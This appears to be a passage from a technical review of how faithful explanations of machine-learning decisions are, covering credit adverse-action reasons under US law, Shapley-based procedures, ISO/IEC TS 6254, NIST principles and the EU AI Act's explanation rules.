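The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders' duty to give accurate reasons also applies when complex algorithms make the decision. It reminded lenders to validate the accuracy of explanation methods that only approximate a model. On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew this circular, along with a later one about the sample forms for notices and dozens of other guidance documents. In the Federal Register (2025), it explained that it wanted to issue guidance only where this reduced the burden on companies, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding guidance. It also said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

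A final rule of April 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending policy could be unlawful because it harmed one group more than others, even if the lender did not intend this. In *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB now holds that the Act does not recognise this kind of liability. The law firm Greenberg Traurig cautions in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that courts may not agree.

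Shanklin and colleagues point out that neither change affected the Act's duty to give reasons or the parts of the official interpretation described above. The 2026 rule also kept the ban on intentional discrimination, the kind that notices mainly discourage. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, but they no longer have a federal circular telling them to check the methods that produce those reasons.

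### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a procedure for selecting the reasons. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Group closely related features into factors that an applicant would understand. For example, three measures of late payments become one factor.
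2. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
3. Take the difference between the denied applicant's score and the reference applicant's, and divide it among the factors using Shapley values, with the reference applicant as the baseline.
4. Report the factors with the largest shares.

The score is the log-odds of default, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability that the applicant will default. A higher score is therefore worse for the applicant.

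Nair and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers. They trained a neural network on ten features and denied anyone with a predicted default probability above 25%. Their reference applicant was at the 75th percentile of every feature and had a default probability of 1.6%. The table shows how the procedure divided the score difference for two denied applicants.

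| Factor | Applicant with a default probability of 29.4% | Applicant with a default probability of 85.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 59.4% | 30.2% |
| Recent credit inquiries | 36.2% | 0% |
| Balances | 3.9% | −5.5% |
| Use of available credit | 0.5% | −0.3% |
| Late payments | 0% | 75.7% |

A negative share means the factor lowered the applicant's score relative to the reference. A notice with two reasons would list credit history and inquiries for the applicant in the middle column, and late payments and credit history for the applicant in the right-hand column.

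The grouping is meant to avoid the out-of-distribution inputs that can result from replacing only one of two strongly correlated features. It also changes the shares. For the applicant with many late payments, the two balance features had separate shares of 0.028 and −0.201 on the log-odds scale, which add up to −0.173, but their share as a group was −0.328. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) says that a lender cannot usually obtain a group's Shapley value by adding up TreeSHAP's values for its features. It also warns that a group can be too broad for a notice. A large share for credit card use does not show whether the problem was high utilization (using much of the available credit), a high balance or a low limit.

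The procedure relies on knowledge of lending as well as mathematics. Nair and colleagues constrained their network so that six of the ten features could affect the predicted risk only in the direction experts expect. More late payments, for example, could never lower it. They argue that a model without such constraints cannot produce reasonable explanations. On a strict reading of faithfulness, however, if an unconstrained model did penalise someone for having too few late payments, an accurate explanation would give that absurd reason, and the fault would lie with the model. The constraint prevents this by changing the model instead of the explanation.

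### Choosing the reference applicant

The choice of reference can change the reasons. Suppose a model's log-odds of default fall by 0.1 for every year of credit history and rise by 0.5 for every recent inquiry. A denied applicant has 3 years of history and 4 inquiries:

| Reference applicant | Share for credit history | Share for inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years of history, 1 inquiry | 2.2 | 1.5 |
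| 8 years of history, 1 inquiry | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The model and the applicant are the same in both rows, but the main reason is credit history in one and inquiries in the other. The shares add up exactly to the score difference in both, so checking the sum cannot show which reference is right. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* averages the shares over several approved applicants but acknowledges that an exact sum does not justify the choice of references.

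Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference open. They report that lenders commonly use very favourable values, and suggest that the median might be more reasonable. Another option is the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant, which shows the smallest changes needed. But this point differs from applicant to applicant, which makes it harder to explain to customers, and it depends on a decision boundary that the lender has only estimated from data. A lender could also consider only the features that the applicant can change.

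### Three choices behind a faithfulness test

Shanklin and colleagues use the Wells Fargo procedure to illustrate a general account of why faithfulness tests disagree. They write each test in the same form:

faithfulness = A[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

Here ν determines which comparisons ω to make, such as running the model with certain features removed. The rule ℓ assesses the model's response to each comparison, and A combines the assessments into one number. They rewrote eight published tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The table shows five of these tests.

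| Test | What it compares with the original input | Favourable response | How it combines the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | The input after a random change | The score changes by the amount the attributions predict | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | The input with a random set of features replaced | The score falls more when the replaced features have larger attributions | Correlation |
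| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | The score falls | Single comparison |
| PGI | The input with its top-ranked features altered | The score moves in either direction | Average |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | The score stays high | Single comparison |

PGI is poorly suited to credit denials because it counts a change in the model's prediction in either direction. It would give a notice a higher score for naming a factor that had helped the applicant, which cannot be a reason for the denial.

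Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests disagree because faithfulness is *incompletely specified*. People agree that an explanation should make accurate claims about the model's behaviour, but they haven't settled what an explanation claims. An attribution of 3 for late payments might predict how far the score would fall without them, or it might only rank late payments above a factor with a 2, and each reading needs a different test. Shanklin and colleagues also consider two other possible causes of the disagreement. People might mean different things by "faithfulness", as they do by "fairness", or the tests might be imperfect measurements of the same quantity.

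The "and" and "or" models strongly support the argument against measurement error. The argument that everyone means the same thing by "faithful" is weaker, because the scheme covers only tests that judge an explanation by the model's scores on different inputs. This leaves out ROAR, which retrains the model. Researchers who look for circuits inside a language model may instead call an explanation faithful if it describes the internal computation. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for a fixed model.

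The Wells Fargo procedure also fits the scheme. Each comparison replaces a group of the applicant's factors with the reference applicant's values, and each group has the same weight as in KernelSHAP. The test then calculates the correlation, across groups, between the fall in the score and the share of the notice's reasons that the group contains. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, among notices with the same number of reasons, this correlation is highest for the notice with the largest total Shapley share. A lender that reports the largest shares has therefore adopted one particular definition of a faithful notice.

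### Two reasons out of four

Shanklin and colleagues give an example where that definition has an awkward result. A short credit history and high utilization together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments raise the log-odds by 3 and inquiries by 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in the score if only this factor is corrected |
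|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Short history and high utilization form an "and" model, so Shapley values split their joint effect equally. A two-reason notice therefore names late payments and inquiries, but correcting either the short history or the high utilization would help the applicant more. If the applicant missed approval by 3.5, correcting the utilization alone would be enough, but correcting the late payments or the inquiries alone would not. If the high utilization was a mistake in the credit report, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

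Ranking the factors instead by the effect of correcting each one alone would put short history and high utilization in the notice. Correcting both lowers the score by only 4, whereas correcting late payments and inquiries lowers it by 5.5. Correcting either short history or high utilization removes their joint effect, so correcting the other adds nothing.

Scoring whole notices instead of single factors gives a third answer. In the next table, removing a factor means replacing its value with the reference applicant's. Scores are measured relative to the reference applicant's score, so the denied applicant starts at 9.5.

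| Reasons in the notice | Total Shapley share (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | **5.5** | 5.5 | **4** |
| Short history and high utilization | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Short history and late payments | 5 | **7** | 6.5 |

Late payments and inquiries are the best pair by sufficiency, as in the Shapley ranking, because they raise the score by 5.5 without the other factors. By comprehensiveness, the best pair is late payments with either short history or high utilization. If infidelity is measured by removing one factor at a time, the best attribution is 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, whose top two factors are short history and high utilization. The three tests from the start of this reference would therefore lead to three different notices for the same applicant.

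Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can fail even more badly. Shanklin and colleagues describe an "or" model, in which a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. Suppose the penalty is 10 and the applicant has both a short history and high utilization. Correcting only one changes nothing, so this ranking puts both last, behind late payments and inquiries, although the penalty is by far the largest part of the score. Each factor has a Shapley value of 5, which ranks both first. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the goal of helping applicants is a reason to question the Shapley ranking but does not provide a rule to replace it.

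A lender could avoid the problem in the small example by giving all four reasons, or by treating short history and high utilization as one factor, which would have a share of 4 and rank first. But many models have far more than four factors. Nair and colleagues group features by correlation, which can miss features that interact strongly without being correlated.

### Which choices the law settles

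The law requires the reasons to come from the model, so a lender may not name a factor that the model did not score, even if that factor predicts the model's decisions well. The AXE metric would be a poor test for a notice because it can give a high score to an explanation that names such a factor.

The law gives some guidance on the choice of reference. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the point of approval, because the notice explains why the lender denied the application instead of approving it. One of the two methods in the official interpretation supports this choice, since it compares the applicant with people who only just passed. The other method uses the average of all applicants, and the CFPB accepts both, so the law permits a reference near the point of approval but does not require one. It is less clear whether the law permits the very favourable reference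 in the Wells Fargo demonstration. That would depend on whether the resulting reasons are "substantially similar" to those of an official method, and Nair and colleagues do not make that comparison.

The law does not settle how to treat joint effects. The interpretation forbids leaving out a principal reason, but does not define "principal" for factors that matter only in combination. Its two methods assume that each factor has its own score. For a model that adds up points, a factor's Shapley share equals the effect of correcting it alone, and the two-reason notice with the largest shares also does best on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. A lender using such a model would still have to choose a reference, but there would be no joint effects to dispute. This is a practical reason to use a scorecard or another interpretable model in lending, in addition to Rudin's general argument.

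### FinRegLab's tests of commercial tools

The nonprofit research organisation FinRegLab tested whether tools on the market can find the reasons for a denial. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, report the results of this work. They built credit models from the records of a large US credit bureau and selected 3,000 applicants whose predicted default probability was above 10%, which they treated as denials. Five companies' tools and four open-source versions each named four features as the reasons for every denial. Two tests then measured how well those features explained the decisions:

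- The *nearest-neighbour test* finds another applicant with similar values for the four features and checks whether the model would reject that person too. If it would not, something else must have mattered. This resembles sufficiency, and it works much like AXE.
- The *perturbation test* changes the four features, mostly in the applicant's favour, and records how far the predicted default probability falls. This resembles comprehensiveness.

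The table shows the average results for the more complex models. "Largest positive SHAP values" refers to tools that listed the four features that most raised the predicted risk.

| How the tool chose the four features | Similar applicants accepted (lower is better) | Change in default probability (more negative is better) | Applicants accepted after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
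| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

LIME did little better than random choice on one test and slightly worse on the other. Nair and colleagues had warned that LIME would not suit denials when the denied and approved applicants are far apart, because it fits a linear model only to the area around one of them. Some SHAP tools also did poorly. They ranked features by the size of the SHAP value and ignored its sign, so they could name a feature that had counted in the applicant's favour. A single setting like this can matter as much as the choice of method. For the worst of these tools, 24% of similar applicants were accepted, compared with at most 6% for every tool that used the largest positive values.

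The good results for SHAP do not resolve the dispute over joint effects, because they are averages over thousands of people and could hide failures for the few whose denial depended on two factors together. Random features are also an easy standard to beat in a model with hundreds of features, most of which hardly affect a given applicant. The perturbation test also used a harder standard, closely correlated features, and the tools that used the largest positive values beat that too. Blattner and Spiess say that, without a known correct answer, they can only compare tools with one another and with these standards.

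Blattner and Spiess's results do support grouping related features. For complex models, even good tools often identified different features for the same denial, because a model may treat mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late as separate features. Most of these disagreements disappeared when they counted related features as one.

They also asked six companies to find changes that would get each applicant accepted within a year, which the law does not require. For complex models, a few realistic changes were often not enough. Even when they are, the model's new score may not predict what would happen to a real applicant. For example, someone who pays off a credit card with a personal loan lowers one debt but raises another. Correcting a false entry in a credit report, however, need not change anything else the applicant does. The effect of changing one factor alone is therefore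 more useful for deciding which entries an applicant should check than for deciding how they should behave.

The study could not test the notices. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some features, so the companies could not translate their results into the reasons that applicants read. Lenders usually translate features into reasons using a fixed list of phrases, and matching features to phrases takes knowledge of lending. Even if a tool correctly identifies four features out of several hundred, the notice can mislead the applicant if the lender matches them to the wrong phrase.

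## ISO/IEC TS 6254 and the search for a general explainability standard

US credit law sets requirements for explanations in one industry. The closest thing to a general standard is ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification published in September 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). ISO and IEC are international bodies whose members are national standards organisations, and they have a joint committee that develops AI standards. INCITS, the US information technology standards committee, has adopted the same text for the United States.

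Following the specification is voluntary. ISO publishes technical specifications, rather than full international standards, when a subject is still developing or its members cannot yet agree. The full text costs 204 Swiss francs, according to ISO/IEC's catalogue. The free preview contains the definitions and the start of the chapter on stakeholders, but only a contents list for the rest.

### Stakeholders and types of method

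The specification describes methods for explaining machine-learning models and AI systems, and gives guidance on which methods suit which purposes, from a system's planning to its retirement. It is meant to help organisations comply with regulations on explainability, including those that use "interpretability" or a similar term instead.

ISO/IEC TS 6254 lists ten groups of stakeholders: users, developers, product or service providers, platform providers, system integrators, data providers, evaluators, auditors, the people a system makes decisions about, and authorities such as regulators. The groups overlap, and one person can need several explanations. In one example, a judge must decide whether to use a program that scores defendants' risk before trial, and later wants to know how reliable the score is in a particular case. The decision calls for a *global* explanation, which covers how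 the model typically works, and the later question calls for a *local* one, which covers a single prediction.

The contents list shows how ISO/IEC classify the methods. Some headings cover the audience's needs, such as its expertise and how deep the explanation should go, and others cover technical constraints, such as "genericity of the method" and "transparency requirements". These two terms presumably refer to the range of models a method works on and how much access to the model it needs. If so, KernelSHAP is very general and needs little access, while TreeSHAP is much less general and needs much more.

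The definitions also separate two meanings of "black box". A *closed box* gives outsiders only its outputs, and an *opaque box* has no inner logic that people can read. A scorecard behind a web service is closed but not opaque, and a language model with public weights is the reverse. A method that needs gradients would work on the language model but not on the scorecard.

### Explanations that need not be faithful

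The specification defines an explanation as a "rationale" or a "justification" expressed so that people can understand it. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision. This is stricter than the usual meaning in research on text, where a rationale is any part of the input offered as a reason. A justification is information that is sufficient to choose the decision, with no assumption about what affected it.

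Suppose a classifier reports a pneumothorax because it has recognised a chest drain, but the X-ray also shows the edge of the collapsed lung. The drain is the rationale, and the lung edge is a justification because it is enough to make the diagnosis. Either one counts as an explanation under this definition, so a hospital could buy a system that qualifies as explainable and never learn that it relies on drains.

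Justifications can be useful. One of the specification's examples is a doctor who has to tell a patient about a serious illness. The patient probably wants to know the medical grounds for the diagnosis, whatever the network based it on. But only a rationale can serve two other purposes that the specification gives for explainability: finding the causes of an incorrect decision and making sure that a decision was taken for the right reasons.

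*Behavioural accuracy* is the closest to faithfulness of the 30 terms that TS 6254 defines. It is the match between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the system's actual decisions. An explanation can have high behavioural accuracy and still be unfaithful, as the race-based rule in Rudin's example could.

The chapter on stakeholders mentions faithfulness directly, but allows developers to sacrifice it for other goals. For people such as loan applicants, it suggests highlighting aspects of the input that they can control, and adds that "the explanation can optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness". A US lender who followed this advice could break the law by omitting a principal reason, such as a short credit history, because the applicant could do little about it.

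### Whether there is a pass mark

The specification has about two pages on evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations. The public text, including the heading of those pages, contains no metric or threshold. A universal pass mark would be surprising, because the stated scope is to describe methods and give guidance. Checking whether those pages recommend particular tests requires the paid text.

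The final version also has an annex called "Concerns and limitations". In ISO/IEC's draft of March 2025, the annex's subheadings included confirmation bias, over-interpretation and excessive persuasion. These show that the drafters knew a convincing explanation can mislead, but the annex is informative, meaning it contains no requirements.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made faithfulness a separate principle in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021):

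- *Explanation*: the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- *Meaningful*: the intended audience can understand them.
- *Explanation accuracy*: they correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

An explanation that named the lung edge when the classifier had used the drain would satisfy the first two principles and fail the third. NIST's principles are therefore stricter than the definitions in TS 6254, although they are also voluntary and set no threshold. The fourth principle covers when a system should answer. Even a perfectly faithful explanation doesn't help a system meet it, for example when a hospital uses a classifier on images from a kind of scanner that was missing from the training data.

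### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding. Three of its articles on explanations concern *high-risk* systems, and they serve different people and apply from different dates. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as assessing creditworthiness or job applications. Other systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, covered by the laws listed in Annex I. A chest X-ray classifier would usually belong to this second group, as a medical device.

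| Article | What it requires | Annex III uses, such as credit scoring | Annex I products, such as medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Organisations that use the system can interpret its output and use it appropriately | From 2 December 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | People who oversee the system can interpret its output correctly and override it | From 2 December 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
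| 86 | People affected by a decision can obtain an explanation | From 2 August 2026, but see below | Not covered |

The later dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. It did not postpone Article 86, so that article applies from 2 August 2026, the general date in *Article 113*, Holistic AI's copy of the amended timetable.

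Probably no one can use Article 86 yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply to Annex III until December 2027. The Omnibus also exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender could therefore install a credit model in 2027, leave its design unchanged and avoid all three articles. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

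Article 86 entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not mention accuracy, but an invented account of the system's role would hardly explain it. A bank might meet the requirement by saying that an employee used the score to screen applications and then checked the applicant's income. It is less clear whether the bank must also explain why the score was low. In the United States, a lender must give reasons that accurately describe the factors it scored.

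None of the three articles names a faithfulness test. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) cites an analysis concluding that the Act's rules are too abstract for specific metrics to be defined easily. The EU expects *harmonised standards* to supply much of the technical detail. Once a reference to such a standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

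These standards are late, and the Omnibus cites the delay as one reason for postponing the rules. On 19 October 2026, the European Commission announced that the Official Journal had published the reference to EN 18286:2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. That standard covers quality management, so it doesn't settle how to interpret outputs under Articles 13 and 14. Outsiders also have trouble following the work. On 27 November, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

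### Where domain knowledge enters

Besides late drafting, a general standard faces another difficulty. An explanation depends on knowledge of a particular field in at least three ways, and the standard can regulate each of them only partly.

An explanation can refer to pixels or to a chest drain, to voltages or to an M-shaped pattern, to single atoms or to a nitro group. TS 6254 notes that a model's input features may differ from what a user enters, because the software can process the data first. The choice of units can change which factor ranks as most important. Suppose a credit model adds up points for risk. Payments 30, 60 and 90 days late contribute 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 points, and a short credit history contributes 1.0. If the four features are ranked separately, credit history comes first. If the three kinds of late payment count as one factor, late payment comes first with 2.1 points.

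A general standard could require developers to state the units their explanations use and show that the model responds to them. It could not list the units for every field, but a standard for a single field could list its own, since lenders already have fixed lists of reasons. However, a fixed list can hide a model's reliance on an unexpected cue, such as text in the corner of an X-ray.

Every attribution compares the input with a reference, often what experts consider normal. A resting pulse of 45 is low for most adults but common in endurance athletes. Suppose a patient with this pulse is dizzy, and a model's risk score rises by 0.1 for every beat below the reference pulse and by 1 for dizziness. With a reference of 70 beats, the pulse contributes 2.5 and is the main reason for the score. If the reference is an athlete's 50 beats, the pulse contributes only 0.5, and dizziness becomes the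 main reason.

A general standard would be more useful if it required developers to justify their baseline and report what happens with another reasonable one, rather than prescribing the same baseline for everyone. A universal baseline of zero, for example, would not represent a normal pulse. Regulation B goes further by describing two acceptable comparison groups, which is possible because every lender has applicants who only just passed.

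Whether an explanation is clear depends on what its audience knows. A radiologist would understand "no lung markings beyond the edge", but most patients would not. A general standard could require testing whether the intended audience understands an explanation, in line with NIST's second principle. The test would have to differ for each audience, and it would not show whether the explanation was true.

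People also need to know something about AI to make sense of an explanation. Doctors may understand that a heat map marks the bones without realising that this is a sign of a biased model. TS 6254 leaves AI literacy outside its concept of explainability. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the EU's Omnibus replaced a duty to ensure that staff have sufficient AI literacy with a duty to support its development, under which no one has to guarantee any specific level. A developer therefore cannot assume that the people reading an explanation know how AI systems fail.

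### Shared definitions and certification

Some people want common definitions and a certificate for systems that meet them. *Standard for XAI* describes one such project, P2976, from the engineering association IEEE. The project aims to define the requirements a system must meet "to be recognized as explainable", with separate categories for partly explainable systems and for fully or strongly explainable ones.

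Shared definitions would solve some problems. For example, time_interpret and Quantus each have a metric named "sufficiency", but the two metrics are different, and a buyer comparing the scores would have no reason to suspect it.

Certification would also work well for software that is supposed to compute a known formula. For example, a certifier could run every library's version of Integrated Gradients on the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The attribution should be 1, within a small numerical error. A library that returned 0.5 would have left out the multiplication by the distance from the baseline. Writing such tests would require no knowledge of medicine or lending, and the results might show which of the two libraries in Peter and colleagues' ECG comparison was wrong.

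Certifying that a whole system is explainable is much harder, because it needs a threshold. If the certificate required a comprehensiveness of at least 0.5, the rationale A would pass in the "and" model but fail in the "or" model, even though A alone is enough to produce the output there. A threshold for sufficiency would reverse the two results.

Developers would also aim for whatever the certificate measured. For example, if it required heat maps to have a hit rate of 50%, extra training like that of Baniecki and colleagues could make a failing classifier pass without making it more accurate.

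### Stating the problem formally

Haufe and colleagues (2026) want each use of an explanation method to begin with a formal statement of the problem the explanation must solve. *Suppressor variables*, which Haufe's group has studied for years, show why this matters. Suppose one sensor records a disease signal plus electrical noise, and a second sensor, the suppressor, records only the same noise. A model that subtracts the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly. If the signal is 2 and the noise is 3, the readings are 5 and 3, and the model's score is 2.

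With a baseline of zero, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both attribute 5 to the first sensor and −3 to the second. These attributions are correct for a developer who wants to know which inputs the model uses, but they would mislead a medical researcher looking for measurements related to the disease, because the second sensor's reading is pure noise.

The developer and the researcher can each state their purpose as a precise requirement. The developer could require each attribution to equal the drop in the score when that reading is set to zero. Setting the second reading to zero raises the score from 2 to 5, so the second sensor's attribution is −3. The researcher could require an attribution of zero for every feature that is statistically independent of the disease. No attribution can satisfy both requirements here, so whether −3 is right depends on which one applies.

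This proposal directly addresses the problem that Shanklin and colleagues identified, that people have not agreed on what an explanation claims. But somebody who knows the field still has to choose the requirement. In credit, for example, a lawyer could define "principal reasons" as the features with the largest Shapley shares, the best comprehensiveness or the best sufficiency. All three definitions are precise, but they can produce three different notices. Formal statements would make the choice visible and open to criticism, which is a considerable improvement.

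Some explanations also serve several purposes. A radiologist may use the same heat map to find a lesion, to decide whether to trust the prediction and to explain the diagnosis to a colleague. The developer would have to write a statement for each use, and might find that one map cannot satisfy all three.

### Moving beyond current explainable AI

Afroogh and colleagues (2026) want research to move beyond current explainable AI, and plenty of evidence supports their dissatisfaction. Popular methods often give conflicting explanations, networks designed to produce their own explanations can highlight irrelevant nodes, and in the randomised trial with hospital clinicians, explanations did little to offset the harm done by a biased model.

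For many purposes, testing the system's behaviour directly may be better. A hospital worried that a classifier relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax can measure its accuracy on patients who have the condition but no drain yet. These are also the patients whom a missed diagnosis would harm. If accuracy is much lower for them, the hospital has confirmed the problem without having to choose a baseline, a layer or a faithfulness metric.

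Direct tests cannot replace explanations everywhere. Someone has to suspect that a model relies on drains before testing for it, and even an unreliable heat map can prompt that suspicion. People also have a legal interest in their own cases. An applicant whose credit report contains a false late payment needs to know that late payments mattered, and the model's overall accuracy of 90% doesn't tell them that. Some explanations already work well, such as the sum of lookup tables in an Explainable Boosting Machine. The case for using direct tests instead is therefore strongest for post-hoc explanations of large neural networks, and weakest for readable models in fields where people are entitled to reasons.

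### Reporting and justifying a test

A more modest standard would leave the choice of faithfulness test to the developer but require a public justification. ISO/IEC (2025) already have a transparency standard of a similar kind, EN ISO/IEC 12792, which gives a common vocabulary for disclosures about AI systems and prescribes no steps. A checklist for explanations could ask for six things:

1. The claim that the explanation makes about the model, and whether it is a rationale or a justification in the sense of TS 6254.
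2. The intended audience and the decision that the explanation should help with.
3. The units and the normal case, with the reasons for choosing them.
4. The method, software version and settings.
5. The faithfulness test, why it suits the claim, and what result would count as a failure.
6. The results of every test run, including scores for random explanations of the same size.

Applying the checklist to some of the earlier cases gives an idea of what it could achieve.

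| Problem | Would the checklist expose it? |
|---|---|
| Two libraries give different versions of Integrated Gradients for the same ECGs | Probably, if the developer tests completeness, because a wrong total would show up |
| A hospital product has heat maps trained to match radiologists' outlines | Yes, because the developer would have to say what a match with outlines shows about the model |
| A language model's attention weights beat 86.4% of random word sets when words are deleted, but only 42.6% when they are replaced | Only if the developer runs both versions |
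| A graph network solves the colour task but gives the green node as its explanation | Only if the developer uses a test such as EST, or a reviewer knows that Fid− can miss this |
| A credit notice leaves out two factors that matter only together | The lender's definition of a main reason would be visible, but nothing would show that it is the right one |

The checklist is most useful when a developer has made a mistake or has not thought about what a test measures. It is less useful when a test looks reasonable but has a weakness that the developer doesn't know about or prefers not to mention. A company could try ten tests, report the most flattering one and write a plausible justification afterwards. Requiring the company to register its test before seeing any results would make this harder, as preregistration does in clinical trials.

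A standard could close another gap by prescribing the few checks that don't depend on an explanation's purpose, such as whether the software computes the formula it is named after. It should be more cautious about requiring an explanation to beat random ones. In the "or" model, a randomly chosen feature is as good a rationale as A, so a correct explanation would fail that test. Reporting the comparison is safer than setting a threshold for it.

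The remaining weakness is that the justifications need qualified reviewers. A loan applicant cannot judge whether a lender chose a sensible reference, and a hospital's purchasing department may not know what Fid− is. The reviewers would have to be auditors or regulators who understand both the tests and the field and can reject a poor justification. Without them, developers would soon reuse the same justification in every report.
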